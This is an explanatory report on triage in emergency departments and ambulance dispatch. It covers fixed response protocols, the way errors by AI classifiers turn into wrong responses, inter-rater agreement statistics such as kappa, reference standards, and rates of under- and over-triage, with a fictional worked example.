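# How AI classification errors spread through fixed response protocols

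## How a classification selects a response

Triage means sorting cases by urgency to decide who gets which response and how soon. Nurses triage patients arriving at an emergency department, and ambulance services triage callers. Most of these organisations use fixed response protocols, or playbooks. A playbook sets out in advance the actions an organisation takes for every case in one category. Security teams keep similar playbooks for computer alerts and threats. The classifier is the person, written rule or AI system that assigns a case to its category.

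Staff collect information about a case, such as a pulse or a caller's description of a collapse. The classifier uses that information to assign the case to one category from a short list. The organisation then looks up the response for that category and carries it out.

A fixed protocol selects a response using only the patient's category. Two patients in the same category get the same response however much they differ, and a patient in the wrong category gets a response designed for a different kind of patient. AI systems now do some of the sorting in emergency call centres, or advise on it, so their mistakes can give patients the wrong response.

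### Five levels in the emergency department

Two American emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, developed the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a triage scale, in 1998. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of emergency departments in the United States use it. A nurse assigns each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent) by working through four decision points in order.

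At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs. If so, the patient is level 1 and the sorting stops there. At decision point B, the nurse assigns level 2 to patients who could soon get worse, have become confused or drowsy, or are in severe pain or distress. This includes someone whose chest pain suggests a heart attack but who doesn't need immediate lifesaving treatment.

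Everyone else counts as stable. At decision point C, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the patient will use before leaving the department. None means level 5, one means level 4, and more than one means level 3. The nurse counts types rather than quantity, so three different blood tests make one resource, while a blood test and a chest X-ray make two. Tablets and crutches don't count as resources. At decision point D, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or a blood oxygen level below 92% should make the nurse reconsider whether the patient belongs at a more urgent level.

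The five levels therefore measure two different things. Levels 1 and 2 record danger, and levels 3 to 5 mostly record expected workload.

ESI also does not prescribe a response. On the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales, the level determines how long the patient can wait for care. ESI sets no waiting time, and each hospital decides what a level 3 patient gets. In practice, staff can still act on the level without further explanation. The Emergency Nurses Association gives the example of a triage nurse who need only tell the nurse in charge, "I need a bed for a level-1 patient".

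Keeping the category separate from the response is hard in a crowded department. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, triage nurses have tended to choose a level based on how many beds are free, and colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient when the department is full. The association calls this pressure "dangerous but not uncommon", and in the 2023 edition it cut wording from decision point B that had encouraged nurses to think about bed space. A nurse who downgrades a patient because no bed is free is choosing the category to fit the available response, which reverses the intended order. The downgrade also makes the records misleading, because a high-risk patient's two-hour wait now looks like a low-risk patient's.

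### Ambulance dispatch codes

Ambulance dispatch shows the lookup more plainly, because different bodies control the categories and the responses. Many services use the Medical Priority Dispatch System, in which a dispatcher asks the caller scripted questions to arrive at a code. The code for a patient with continuous or repeated seizures is 12-D-2, where 12 is the protocol for convulsions, D (for DELTA) is one of six levels, and 2 identifies the description within that level (Clawson and Dernocoeur, 2001, *Determinant Codes Versus Response*).

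The academy that owns the system maintains the codes and forbids local changes to them, but each ambulance agency decides, under its own medical director, what to send for each code. The agency chooses the type of crew (paramedics with advanced training, or a basic crew) and whether the crew drives with lights and siren, labeled HOT, or with ordinary traffic, labeled COLD. One agency might respond to 12-D-2 with a paramedic ambulance running HOT, while another with fewer paramedics might respond differently.

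The six levels, from ECHO down through DELTA, CHARLIE, BRAVO and ALPHA to OMEGA, reflect two separate questions, how fast help should arrive and how skilled it should be. Clawson and Dernocoeur therefore warn against reading them as a scale of severity, as a newcomer probably would. In one system they describe, a CHARLIE call usually gets paramedics at normal speed and a BRAVO call usually gets the nearest basic crew with lights and siren, so it is not obvious which category is more urgent.

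### Why organisations fix responses in advance

The most obvious reason to fix responses in advance is speed. A committee of doctors, managers and field staff can spend weeks deciding how to respond to a seizure call, so the dispatcher who takes one only has to look up the response.

Consistency matters too, partly because people under stress tend to send more help than is needed. Clawson and Dernocoeur use the example of unexplained abdominal pain, which frightens callers and dispatchers alike but is rarely an emergency before the patient reaches hospital. They also report figures from the fire district in Tualatin, Oregon, which introduced priority dispatch in 1985. Before the change, crews used lights and siren on all 905 calls in the study period. Afterwards they used them on 406 of 1,057 calls, or 38%, and the average response time rose by 27 seconds, from 4:31 to 4:58. Fast driving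 injures people, and these figures give an idea of how much unnecessary urgency a protocol can remove, although they come from a simple before-and-after comparison with no information on how the patients fared.

Fixed categories also leave a record that others can audit. If every service codes a seizure the same way, a manager can compare one city with another or check whether a dispatcher followed the protocol. Clawson and Dernocoeur advise agencies to write down their reasons whenever they assign a code a response other than the usual one for its level, because that document becomes the agency's own standard of practice if a case goes to court.

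The last reason is to depend less on individual skill, though a playbook achieves this only partly. It removes the need for skill in choosing the response, but someone still has to choose the category. The Emergency Nurses Association intends ESI for nurses with both emergency and triage experience, and says training can only partly make up for a lack of it. Even so, the studies it cites found that nurses assigned the right level 59% of the time, and about 43% of the time for the high-risk patients at decision point B. A fixed protocol thus moves most of the judgement into classification, the step for which organisations are now trying AI.

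### What the category leaves out

The classifier discards most of its information about the case when it picks a category, and looking up the response can discard more. The version of the dispatch system that Clawson and Dernocoeur describe has 296 codes, so an agency could in theory have 296 different responses, but the average agency appeared to use about three.

The code keeps some of the lost detail. Code 12-C-3 means a seizure in a patient with a history of heart disease, and a crew that sees it can bring the right equipment even if the agency sends the same ambulance to every CHARLIE-level seizure. In other cases, the designers had to restore detail with a suffix. A stabbing and a shooting share the code 27-D-3, but the system adds an "s" or a "g" because responders need to keep further away from a gun than from a knife.

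Classification also usually discards doubt about the case. A dispatcher who is almost certain that a call is minor enters the same code as one who is wavering, so the lookup treats the two calls alike. An AI classifier often produces a probability for each category, but the system loses that information when it keeps only the most likely label.

Each category also contains a mixture of patients, and the response has to suit the mixture. This becomes a problem when ambulances run short. *Dispatch Categories as Indicators of Out of Hospital Time Critical Interventions* (2024) links dispatch categories to what crews did on the scene and what emergency departments later found, in order to identify which categories a service can safely hold in a queue. The study covers every 911 response in eight American ambulance systems between January 2021 and June 2023. A service that uses such a list accepts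 that a few people in a "safe" category will need help quickly, and it cannot tell from the code which ones.

Dispatchers have some discretion to use information that the code leaves out. Under the rules in Clawson and Dernocoeur, they may always send more help than the protocol recommends, but may send less only if the patient's condition or situation has since improved.

### Three roles for an AI

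An AI can enter this process in three ways, and the same mistake has different consequences in each.

An AI system can suggest a category, which a person then accepts or changes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency describes the technology this way in *How Is AI Being Integrated into Emergency Communications Centers (ECCs)?* (2025), as a decision-support tool that centres are gradually adopting to assist their staff. A wrong suggestion does harm only if the person accepts it.

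An AI can assign the category of a case. Its label goes into the record, and a person carries out whatever the playbook prescribes for that category. That person may still notice that something is wrong, but nobody has asked them to check. Even if the AI only suggests categories, a dispatcher who accepts every suggestion has in effect let the AI assign them.

A classification can also start the response directly, with no person in between. Call centres have moved towards this for their least urgent calls. Iowa Public Radio's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) reports that some short-staffed centres now let AI handle non-emergency calls. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts is phasing in a multilingual system for the same purpose. For a parking complaint,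 the conversation with the AI may be the whole response. This becomes risky when someone with chest pain calls the non-emergency line, because the AI then has to recognise that the call is an emergency.

Outsiders often cannot tell which role a system has. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without telling the public, EMS1 reported in *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). A 2019 memo had warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race. The department had not addressed that warning when it began using the technology on live calls in 2023, according to FireRescue1 in *Tech officer* (2026), and experts now want it to suspend the system until a public evaluation is complete. The evaluation would need to establish early whether dispatchers see the AI's output before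 they act, because an error rate means little without that information.

Many 911 centres besides Seattle's are trying the technology. Carey's *Survey* (December 2026) reported that 42% of American 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. The figure covers any kind of AI, including transcription and translation, so the share of centres that let AI influence a call's category must be smaller.

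### Counting the errors

Researchers use a confusion matrix to measure how often a classifier makes each kind of error. The matrix is a table with a row for each true category and a column for each category the classifier assigned. The true category comes from a reference standard, which is the judgement or outcome the researchers treat as correct.

From here on, this report uses a fictional ambulance service as its example. The service receives 10,000 calls, of which 200 are critical, 1,800 urgent and 8,000 minor. An AI classifies the calls as follows.

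| True category | AI assigns critical | AI assigns urgent | AI assigns minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 25 | 5 | 200 |
| Urgent | 180 | 1,440 | 180 | 1,800 |
| Minor | 80 | 1,120 | 6,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 430 | 2,585 | 6,985 | 10,000 |

The correct answers, on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, add up to 8,410, so the AI's accuracy is 84.1%. A classifier that labelled every call minor would still score 80% while missing every emergency.

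Under-triage means placing a case in a less urgent category than it needed. These cases lie to the right of the table's diagonal and total 25 + 5 + 180 = 210 calls. Over-triage means placing a case in a more urgent category than it needed. These cases lie to the left of the diagonal and total 180 + 80 + 1,120 = 1,380 calls. Both terms require categories that follow a single order of urgency. The three categories here meet that requirement, but the dispatch system's BRAVO and CHARLIE levels do not quite meet it.

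Two further measures, sensitivity and specificity, require a yes-or-no question, such as "is this call critical?" Sensitivity is the share of cases where the answer is yes that the classifier labels correctly. The AI labelled 170 of the 200 critical calls critical, so its sensitivity was 85%. Specificity is the share of cases where the answer is no that the classifier labels correctly. The AI labelled 9,540 of the 9,800 other calls as not critical, so its specificity was about 97.3%.

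Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the question the service asks. If it asks instead whether a call is more than minor, the AI catches 1,815 of 2,000 such calls, so its sensitivity rises to about 91%. Its specificity falls to 85%, because it gave 1,200 of the 8,000 minor calls a more urgent label. Anyone who quotes a triage system's sensitivity should therefore state which urgency levels count as a "yes".

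None of these measures reflects how bad each error is, which requires a separate table of harms, the loss matrix. But the playbook already determines what each error leads to. If the service sends paramedics with lights and siren to every call that the AI labels critical, it sends them 430 times, including 260 times to callers who needed a lesser response, while 30 people in critical condition get a slower response. If the service also lets an AI handle the minor calls alone, 185 callers with critical or urgent problems start out with no dispatcher on the line.

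## Agreement between raters and what it shows about an AI

The confusion matrix for the fictional ambulance service assumes that someone knows the true category of all 10,000 calls, which real services rarely do. A patient who did well after a fast response may have needed it or might have recovered without it, and finding out what happened to every caller classified as minor takes a lot of work. Researchers often do something easier and ask two or more people to classify the same cases separately. Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different raters put the same case in the same category.

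High reliability does not guarantee accuracy, because two raters can agree and both be wrong. Suppose two nurses learned from the same teacher to attribute chest pain in young women to anxiety. They would give these patients the same triage level every time and get a perfect score in a reliability study. Low reliability does show that some ratings are wrong, because two nurses who give the same patient different levels can't both be right, but it doesn't show which ratings are wrong.

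A group of nurses can rate patients consistently and still place many of them at the wrong level. Van der Wulp's *Reliability and validity of emergency department triage systems* found this in a study of the Manchester Triage System, a British five-level scale, where consistency was "substantial" but so were the percentages of patients at the wrong level. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, 69 Swiss nurses rated 30 written cases and reached a reliability of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement. Most of them (54) felt confident or very confident about rating such cases, but neither the reliability score nor the nurses' confidence measures how many of the ratings were right.

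### Subtracting chance agreement

Two dispatchers who label most calls minor will often match by luck. Kappa is a measure of agreement that subtracts this luck. MedCalc's *Inter-Rater Agreement (Kappa)* defines it as a share of the agreement that remains once chance agreement is removed:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, researchers call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect.

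In the fictional service, the true categories can serve as the first rater and the AI as the second. They match on 84.1% of calls, so observed agreement is 0.841. Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. The first rater labels 2% of calls critical and the AI labels 4.3% critical, so by chance both would choose critical for 0.02 × 0.043 = 0.0009 of calls. The same calculation gives 0.18 × 0.2585 = 0.0465 for urgent and 0.80 × 0.6985 = 0.5588 for minor. Chance agreement is the total, 0.606, so kappa is (0.841 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606), or about 0.60.

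An accuracy of 84% therefore corresponds to a kappa at the top of the "moderate" band. Correcting for chance lowers the score even more for a classifier that labels every call minor. Its kappa is 0 because chance agreement accounts for all of its 80% accuracy.

### The same AI with a different mix of calls

Kappa depends on how common each category is, as well as on how well the raters do. The table below covers the fictional AI with different mixes of callers. In every mix, the AI recognises 85% of critical calls, 80% of urgent calls and 85% of minor calls, and its mistakes follow the same pattern.

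| Service | Critical | Urgent | Minor | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency line | 40 | 360 | 9,600 | 84.8% | 0.27 |
| Fictional ambulance service | 200 | 1,800 | 8,000 | 84.1% | 0.60 |
| Service with many serious calls | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 83.5% | 0.74 |

Accuracy barely changes across the three services, while kappa nearly triples. The low kappa for the non-emergency line reflects a real problem, since only 288 of the 1,637 calls that the AI labels urgent there are urgent. But a manager who compared the kappas without knowing each service's mix of urgent and non-urgent calls would wrongly conclude that the services had bought different products.

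A small difference in raw agreement can accompany a large difference in kappa. *Emergency Severity index* (Mirhaghi et al., 2015) reported 79% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 (moderate) among nurses, compared with 85% and 0.81 (almost perfect) among experts.

### Partial credit for near misses

Ordinary kappa counts a one-level disagreement as heavily as a four-level one. Weighted kappa counts smaller disagreements less. The most common version in triage research, quadratic weighting, weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings, so on a five-level scale a one-level disagreement counts one-sixteenth as much as a four-level one.

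*Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales* (Worster, Gilboy and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual reason for weighting kappa by the size of the disagreement. If one nurse chooses level 5, a colleague who chooses level 4 disagrees much less than one who chooses level 1. The weighting is sensible, but it can make mediocre agreement look excellent. For example, one nurse might rate 1,000 patients and put 200 at each of the five levels. A second nurse might agree about half the patients at each level and put the other half one level away, split evenly up and down where the scale allows. The two nurses would match on 50% of patients, and their ordinary kappa would be 0.38, but their quadratically weighted kappa would be 0.86.

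Something close to this happened in a trial by Worster and colleagues, which randomly assigned ten Canadian triage nurses to two groups of five. One group had three hours of training in ESI, which was new to them. The other had a three-hour refresher on the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS), which all ten already used. Each nurse then rated the same 200 written cases alone. The quadratically weighted kappa was 0.89 for ESI and 0.91 for CTAS.

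Yarnold (2014), in *How to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability of Ratings Made on Ordinal Scales*, reanalyzed the same ratings by comparing the nurses in pairs. Pairs using CTAS chose the same level for 37.0% to 52.5% of cases. Of the ten pairs using ESI, four fitted a model of straightforward agreement and chose the same level for 57.8% to 61.5% of cases. The other six disagreed systematically, mostly over levels 1 and 2, and each included at least one of the same two nurses. On Yarnold's index, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, the ESI pairs scored from 28.6 to 59.9 and the CTAS pairs from 22.8 to 53.6. Yarnold judged most of this agreement moderate and called the earlier estimates of almost perfect agreement "untenable".

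That verdict seems too strong. The imaginary nurses match half the time and still have a weighted kappa of 0.86, so both sets of numbers can be true of the same data. The nurses often chose different levels, but rarely ones that were far apart. Yarnold's finding about levels 1 and 2 is also based on few ratings, because only one of the 200 cases was a level 1 patient. But the plain percentages don't depend on the choice of index, and a hospital that read only "0.89" would not guess them.

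Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, also argues that weighted kappa grossly understates one-category disagreements, and that kappa is inflated further because most samples include few patients who are very sick or have very minor complaints. When van der Wulp and van Stel weighted each kind of mistriage by its seriousness, the reported reliability of triage systems fell (*Adjusting weigthed kappa for severity of mistriage decreases reported reliability*).

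### What the pooled studies found

In the meta-analysis *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020) pooled the results of 13 studies from five countries. They obtained a coefficient of 0.727 (95% confidence interval 0.650 to 0.790), which they considered acceptable for triage. The scales differed widely.

| Scale | Pooled coefficient | 95% interval | Evidence |
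|---|---|---|---|
| Australasian | 0.25 | 0.20–0.30 | three studies, all Australian |
| Canadian (CTAS) | 0.57 | 0.37–0.72 | three studies, all Canadian |
| Manchester | 0.76 | 0.52–0.88 | one Dutch study with two subgroups |
| ESI | 0.81 | 0.71–0.88 | five studies |

This table is not a sound basis for choosing a scale. Including two studies raised the ESI's unweighted kappa from 0.672 to 0.787. Results also varied across studies far more than sampling error would explain, and the studies differed in who did the rating and which kind of kappa they reported. Since kappa depends on the mix of patients, some of the difference between scales may come from differences between the patients studied.

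The Australasian scale has a plausible weakness of its own. Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi (2017), in *The Australasian Triage Scale Level 5 Criteria may need to be revised*, cite another pooled value for it, 0.390, which is higher but still only fair. They point out that the scale uses the same criteria for levels 4 and 5, so an alert patient with normal breathing and circulation can go in either. An older study listed in the systematic review *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components* fits this explanation. In that study, 31 Australian nurses rated ten scenarios, with 79% agreement at level 3 and 38.7% at level 5. The review graded nine of its eleven reliability studies, including this one, as low quality.

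Yarnold (2015) concluded in *Estimating Inter-Rater Reliability Using Pooled Data Induces Paradoxical Confounding* that estimates from pooled ratings probably overstate reliability. Yarnold compared ESI ratings pooled within and across studies with the same ratings taken one pair of nurses at a time. The pooled results showed Simpson's paradox, in which combined data display a pattern that the separate groups do not. Ebrahimi and colleagues averaged coefficients rather than raw ratings, so this problem would affect their overall estimate only through the individual studies, and nobody has worked out by how much.

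### Five language models, mostly within one level

Researchers now use the same statistics to judge AI. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) gave five language models 18,714 short descriptions of emergency patients, built from a Boston hospital's records, and compared the models' ESI levels with those staff had assigned. The descriptions included age, gender, main complaint, vital signs and medicines.

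When simply told to assign a level, the models chose the same level as staff in 35.0% to 44.3% of cases and came within one level in 82.9% to 92.7%. Their quadratically weighted kappas ranged from 0.436 to 0.598. Google's Gemini-3-Flash did best on all three measures, but it put 78% of the patients whom staff had assigned to level 1 at level 2. Staff had assigned level 1 to 16.8% of the patients in the sample, while Gemini-3-Flash assigned it to 1.6%. The other four models also used level 1 too rarely.

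A "within one level" score counts all those patients as successes. The failure would be even easier to miss in the hospital itself, because Young and Matthews deliberately over-sampled the rarer levels and only 5.9% of the hospital's actual patients were level 1. If the model made the same mistake there, it would misplace fewer than 5% of all patients, which would barely lower the kappa for the whole department.

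The result has limitations. The models read text, whereas a triage nurse can see how hard a patient is working to breathe, so a patient who is obviously dying in person may seem merely ill from the recorded numbers. The human levels also contain errors, and newer models may do better. Even so, the five models were weakest at level 1, which undercuts an assumption in the older research. Worster and colleagues were not concerned about having only one level 1 case, because they reasoned that even a lay person recognises such patients at once and that more of them could only have raised the kappa.

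### When one level changes the response

Weighted kappa treats every one-level disagreement as equally small, but a playbook attaches a different response to each level, and the differences between those responses are uneven. According to Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi, the longest acceptable wait on the Australasian scale is zero at level 1, 10 minutes at level 2, 30 at level 3, 60 at level 4 and 120 at level 5. A patient rated level 5 instead of level 4 may wait an extra hour, usually without harm, while one rated level 2 instead of level 1 may wait an extra ten minutes, which is too long for someone who has stopped breathing.

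ESI levels are similarly uneven, because the line between levels 1 and 2 concerns danger to life, while the line between levels 3 and 4 mostly concerns workload. Ebrahimi and colleagues object to weighted kappa because a one-category error can endanger the life of a critically ill patient. But if an ambulance agency sends the same crew for two neighbouring codes, a dispatcher who confuses them does no harm. Whether a near miss is harmless depends on the response protocol, which kappa does not take into account.

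### The argument from human-level agreement

Many evaluations of triage AI rely, openly or not, on an argument like this one:

1. Hospitals accept the amount of disagreement that exists between nurses, since they let any qualified nurse do triage.
2. The AI agrees with nurses as often as nurses agree with each other.
3. A classifier that agrees with nurses that often makes mistakes no worse than a nurse's.
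4. Therefore the AI is good enough to do a nurse's job at triage.

The argument is strong against anyone who demands perfection. If two experienced nurses agree on half their cases, it makes little sense to reject an AI because it sometimes disagrees with one of them.

An AI can agree with a human rater as well as a colleague would. In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) further trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 117,000 records from a children's hospital, each with the ESI level that a nurse had assigned. On 353 test cases, the model's agreement with the nurses rose from 48.3% to 74.1%. Physicians who reviewed 100 of the cases agreed with the nurses about as often, 74% of the time. However, the study left out level 1 patients and favoured cases with unusually complete notes.

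Whether an AI appears to agree with nurses as well as they agree with each other can also depend on the measure. Gemini-3-Flash matched the Boston staff on 44.3% of cases, within the range Yarnold found for pairs of Canadian nurses using CTAS, but its weighted kappa of 0.598 is far below the same nurses' 0.91. The cases and scales were different, so neither comparison is a fair test, but a vendor could cite the match rate and a critic the kappa. A proper comparison would have the AI and several nurses rate the same patients.

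Even if the AI passes that test, the argument fails at its third premise, that equal agreement means equally bad mistakes.

An AI can agree closely with nurses without being accurate, because it may have learned its answers from them. A model trained to predict the nurse's triage level learns the nurse's habits, including the bad ones, and then scores well for repeating them. Aljohani and colleagues warn that their own model, trained on records from a hospital where over-triage at level 3 routinely exceeds 25%, may reproduce such practices. Scoring by agreement can also make a more accurate AI look worse. If nurses are right 59% of the time, as in the studies that the Emergency Nurses Association cites, a flawless AI would agree with them on only 59% of patients, and an AI that imitated them well would score higher.

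The second reason is that copies of one model make the same mistakes. In the fictional service, the AI misses 30 of the 200 critical calls. Suppose a dispatcher also misses 30 of them, or 15%. A second dispatcher who is just as fallible but makes unrelated mistakes would miss only four or five of those 30. Real dispatchers would miss more, because they find some of the same calls hard. A second copy of the AI would miss nearly all of the 30 calls that the first copy missed. When Young and Matthews ran Gemini-3-Flash twice on the same descriptions, it changed its answer on 2 of 499.

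Giving the copies different instructions did not help in the one test available. Aljohani and colleagues built three versions of their trained model and took a majority vote. They told one version to put safety first, another to follow the guidelines strictly and the third to estimate resources. Disagreement with the nurses rose from 25.9% to 33.2%, and under-triage rose from about 13% to 25%.

Shared mistakes can also affect the same groups of people everywhere. *EQUITRIAGE* compared pairs of patient records that differed only in gender and first name. For chest pain, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Nurses have gender biases too, but these vary in strength from one nurse to the next, whereas every hospital using that model with the same instructions would get the same bias. A small change to the instructions can also affect all those hospitals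 at once, while a memo to staff could not change a whole profession's judgement overnight. When asked to reason step by step, Gemini-3-Flash put 93% of patients at level 1, and its weighted kappa fell from 0.598 to 0.006.

Human errors vary more than an AI's, which gives a hospital some protection. The two nurses in Yarnold's reanalysis who used ESI in their own way would have affected the patients on their own shifts, and a colleague on the next shift might have noticed. But variation also makes a patient's level depend partly on who is at the desk, and a manager has to find and retrain each nurse separately. An AI that consistently puts level 1 patients at level 2 is easier to correct, since one new rule could send all its level 2 cases with certain vital signs to a nurse for a second look. To notice the pattern, though, the hospital needs the AI's errors broken down by level, which a single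 kappa does not provide.

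## Measuring under-triage and over-triage against a reference standard

Researchers need a reference standard to count an AI's errors at each triage level, but no perfect one exists because nobody can directly observe how urgent a patient's case was. They therefore use observable substitutes. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen et al., 2019) reviewed 66 studies and found that hospital admission was the most common substitute (47 studies), followed by length of stay (27), resource use (14), admission to intensive care (13), death in the emergency department (12), expert opinion (9) and cost (8). Most studies used more than one.

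Length of stay and cost depend heavily on how a department runs, which makes them weak reference standards for triage. The three serious alternatives are expert judgement, the resources a patient later used, and the patient's outcome. The same nurse or AI can have a very different error rate under each standard.

### Expert judgement

Researchers can give doctors a description of a case and ask which triage level it should have received. The doctors can judge the case using only what the triage nurse knew at the time, so later treatment doesn't affect their answer. Doctors' judgment is also the only one of the three standards that works for invented cases, so most tests of chatbots rely on it.

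Expert judgement is an imperfect reference standard because experts disagree with each other, for the same reasons that nurses do. They also work from a written description instead of seeing the patient, and a reviewer who knows which level the nurse chose may be influenced by it. Zachariasse and colleagues thought written scenarios so prone to bias that they excluded every study based on them.

Experts are expensive, so some researchers ask an AI to draft the reference labels. In Zhou and Li (2026), *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled 300 patient messages, then two researchers checked the labels and changed 114 of them (38%). Without that check, the study would have scored other models against labels its own researchers considered wrong.

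### The resources a patient later used

An ESI level is partly a prediction of workload, so researchers can compare it with what the patient later needed. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, using electronic records from 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in northern California. Five emergency physicians and three nurses wrote rules for each level. Under these rules, a level 3 patient was under-triaged if staff later gave a critical treatment, such as a breathing machine or certain emergency drugs. A level 2 or 3 patient was over-triaged if staff used fewer than two kinds of resource.

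Software can apply such rules to millions of visits. When the clinicians read 200 records themselves, they agreed with the software on 96%. But the same clinicians had written the rules, so the check shows only that the software applied the rules as intended, not that the rules pick out the urgent patients.

The rules sometimes classify a nurse's correct use of ESI as an error. ESI allows a nurse to put a patient in severe pain at level 2. If the cause turns out to be harmless and the patient goes home with tablets, which don't count as a resource, the rules classify the decision as over-triage. Sax and colleagues acknowledge that pain, distress and confusion are hard to capture from electronic records.

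Resource use also depends on the doctor, and perhaps on the triage level itself. Sax and colleagues cite research in which emergency physicians differed twofold in the resources they used, and they suggest that poor sorting of low-risk patients may have influenced what doctors ordered. If so, some over-triage goes undetected, because when a level 3 assignment prompts a doctor to order a blood test and an X-ray, those tests make the assignment count as correct.

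A patient's condition can also change after triage. Many level 3 patients counted as under-triaged because they later received an emergency drug, and in about half of those cases the drug was concentrated dextrose, which treats dangerously low blood sugar. Some of these patients probably arrived with low blood sugar. Others may have developed it during a long wait without food, in which case the level was right when the nurse assigned it. The researchers used the time of each treatment to account for such changes, but they say this can't fully account for unexpected deterioration.

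### The patient's outcome

Death and admission to intensive care seem to be firmer evidence of urgency, but deaths in the emergency department are too rare for most comparisons. In the studies that Zachariasse and colleagues could compare, an average of 0.2% of adults and less than 0.01% of children died there. Admission to intensive care is more common, and by that standard the triage systems recognised 58% to 88% of high-urgency adults, depending on the study.

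A more basic problem with judging urgency by outcome is that treatment changes the outcome. Someone with a severe allergic reaction may be close to death on arrival and go home the same day after an injection of adrenaline. A reference standard based only on outcome would wrongly classify that patient as non-urgent.

This can make a good classifier look bad. In the fictional ambulance service, the AI recognises 170 of the 200 critical calls. Suppose fast treatment keeps 100 of those 170 callers out of intensive care, but the other 70 and the 30 it missed are admitted. Researchers who use intensive care admission as the reference standard would find 100 critical patients, of whom the AI recognised 70. Its measured sensitivity would fall from 85% to 70%, and the 100 people whom the fast response helped most would count as over-triaged. Better treatment would lower the score further. An AI trained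 to predict intensive care admission could also learn to rate treatable emergencies as less urgent.

Each standard fails in a different way, so an evaluation is more convincing if it uses two. For example, a hospital could apply resource rules to all its records and have experts review a sample without knowing the original triage level or the outcome. Anyone who publishes an error rate should name the standard used to calculate it.

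### Choosing the denominator

Even with a perfect reference standard, the same errors can produce very different rates, depending on the denominator. Here are the fictional AI's under-triage rates with four denominators.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all calls with too low a label | 210 of 10,000 | 2.1% |
| Share of critical and urgent calls with too low a label | 210 of 2,000 | 10.5% |
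| Share of critical calls with too low a label | 30 of 200 | 15% |
| Share of calls labelled minor that were more serious | 185 of 6,985 | 2.6% |

All four rates are correct. The 2.1% is low mainly because its denominator includes 8,000 minor calls, which no classifier could under-triage because there is no lower category. A person having a heart attack faces a risk closer to 15%. The 2.6% is useful to a manager deciding whether an AI can handle calls without a dispatcher when it labels them minor.

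An under-triage rate calculated over all calls also falls when a service gets a larger share of minor calls. On the non-emergency line in the previous section, the same AI would under-triage 42 of 10,000 calls, or 0.4%, while still missing 15% of the critical ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.4% rate without mentioning the missed critical calls.

The over-triage rate also depends on which calls are in the denominator. The AI over-triages 13.8% of all calls, but 60% of the calls it labels critical are not critical. The second figure is more relevant to crews who drive with lights and siren to every call labeled critical.

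### Five million adult visits

Sax and colleagues applied their rules to 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020. They found that nurses had under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%.

The 3.3% is a share of all patients who came in, including those who didn't need a critical treatment. Nurses put 65.9% of the patients who did need one at level 1 or 2, so they missed about a third. They under-triaged 60.9% of the most critically ill patients, most of whom needed a lifesaving treatment within an hour of arrival.

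Most of the patients in that last figure (46.8% of the group) were at level 2, where staff would still have treated them as high-risk. The other 14.1%, at levels 3 to 5, are more worrying. *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions* applies the same rules to three dangerous conditions to measure the delays linked to such errors. The rules also set a standard of perfect foresight about what each patient would need, so no nurse or AI could reach 100%.

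Much of the over-triage was less serious than it sounds. About a quarter of it involved patients at level 2 or 3 who used no resources. In many of the other cases, the nurse expected the patient to need at least two kinds of resource but the patient used only one, so the nurse had overestimated the workload rather than the danger.

The same research programme produced a much worse result for children. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) covers 1,016,816 visits to the same 21 departments in the same years. Nurses chose the correct level in only 34.1% of visits, with 58.5% over-triaged and 7.4% under-triaged. Part of this gap may come from the reference standard. A feverish toddler can look alarming on arrival and then need only an examination and oral medicine. If the standard's rules for children resemble those for adults, a nurse's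 caution in such a case would be counted as over-triage.

Both studies used version 4 of ESI, so neither measures how nurses do with the 2023 edition.

### Differences by race and sex

An average error rate can hide worse triage for some groups of patients. Based on counts reported by Sax and colleagues, nurses under-triaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients, and over-triaged 34.6% of Black patients and 26.0% of White patients. After adjusting for age, illness, vital signs, hospital and other factors, the researchers found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage and a 4.6% higher relative risk of over-triage than White patients. The gap was wider between Black men and White women, at 41.0% for under-triage and 9.9% for over-triage. Men were more likely than women to be under-triaged or over-triaged.

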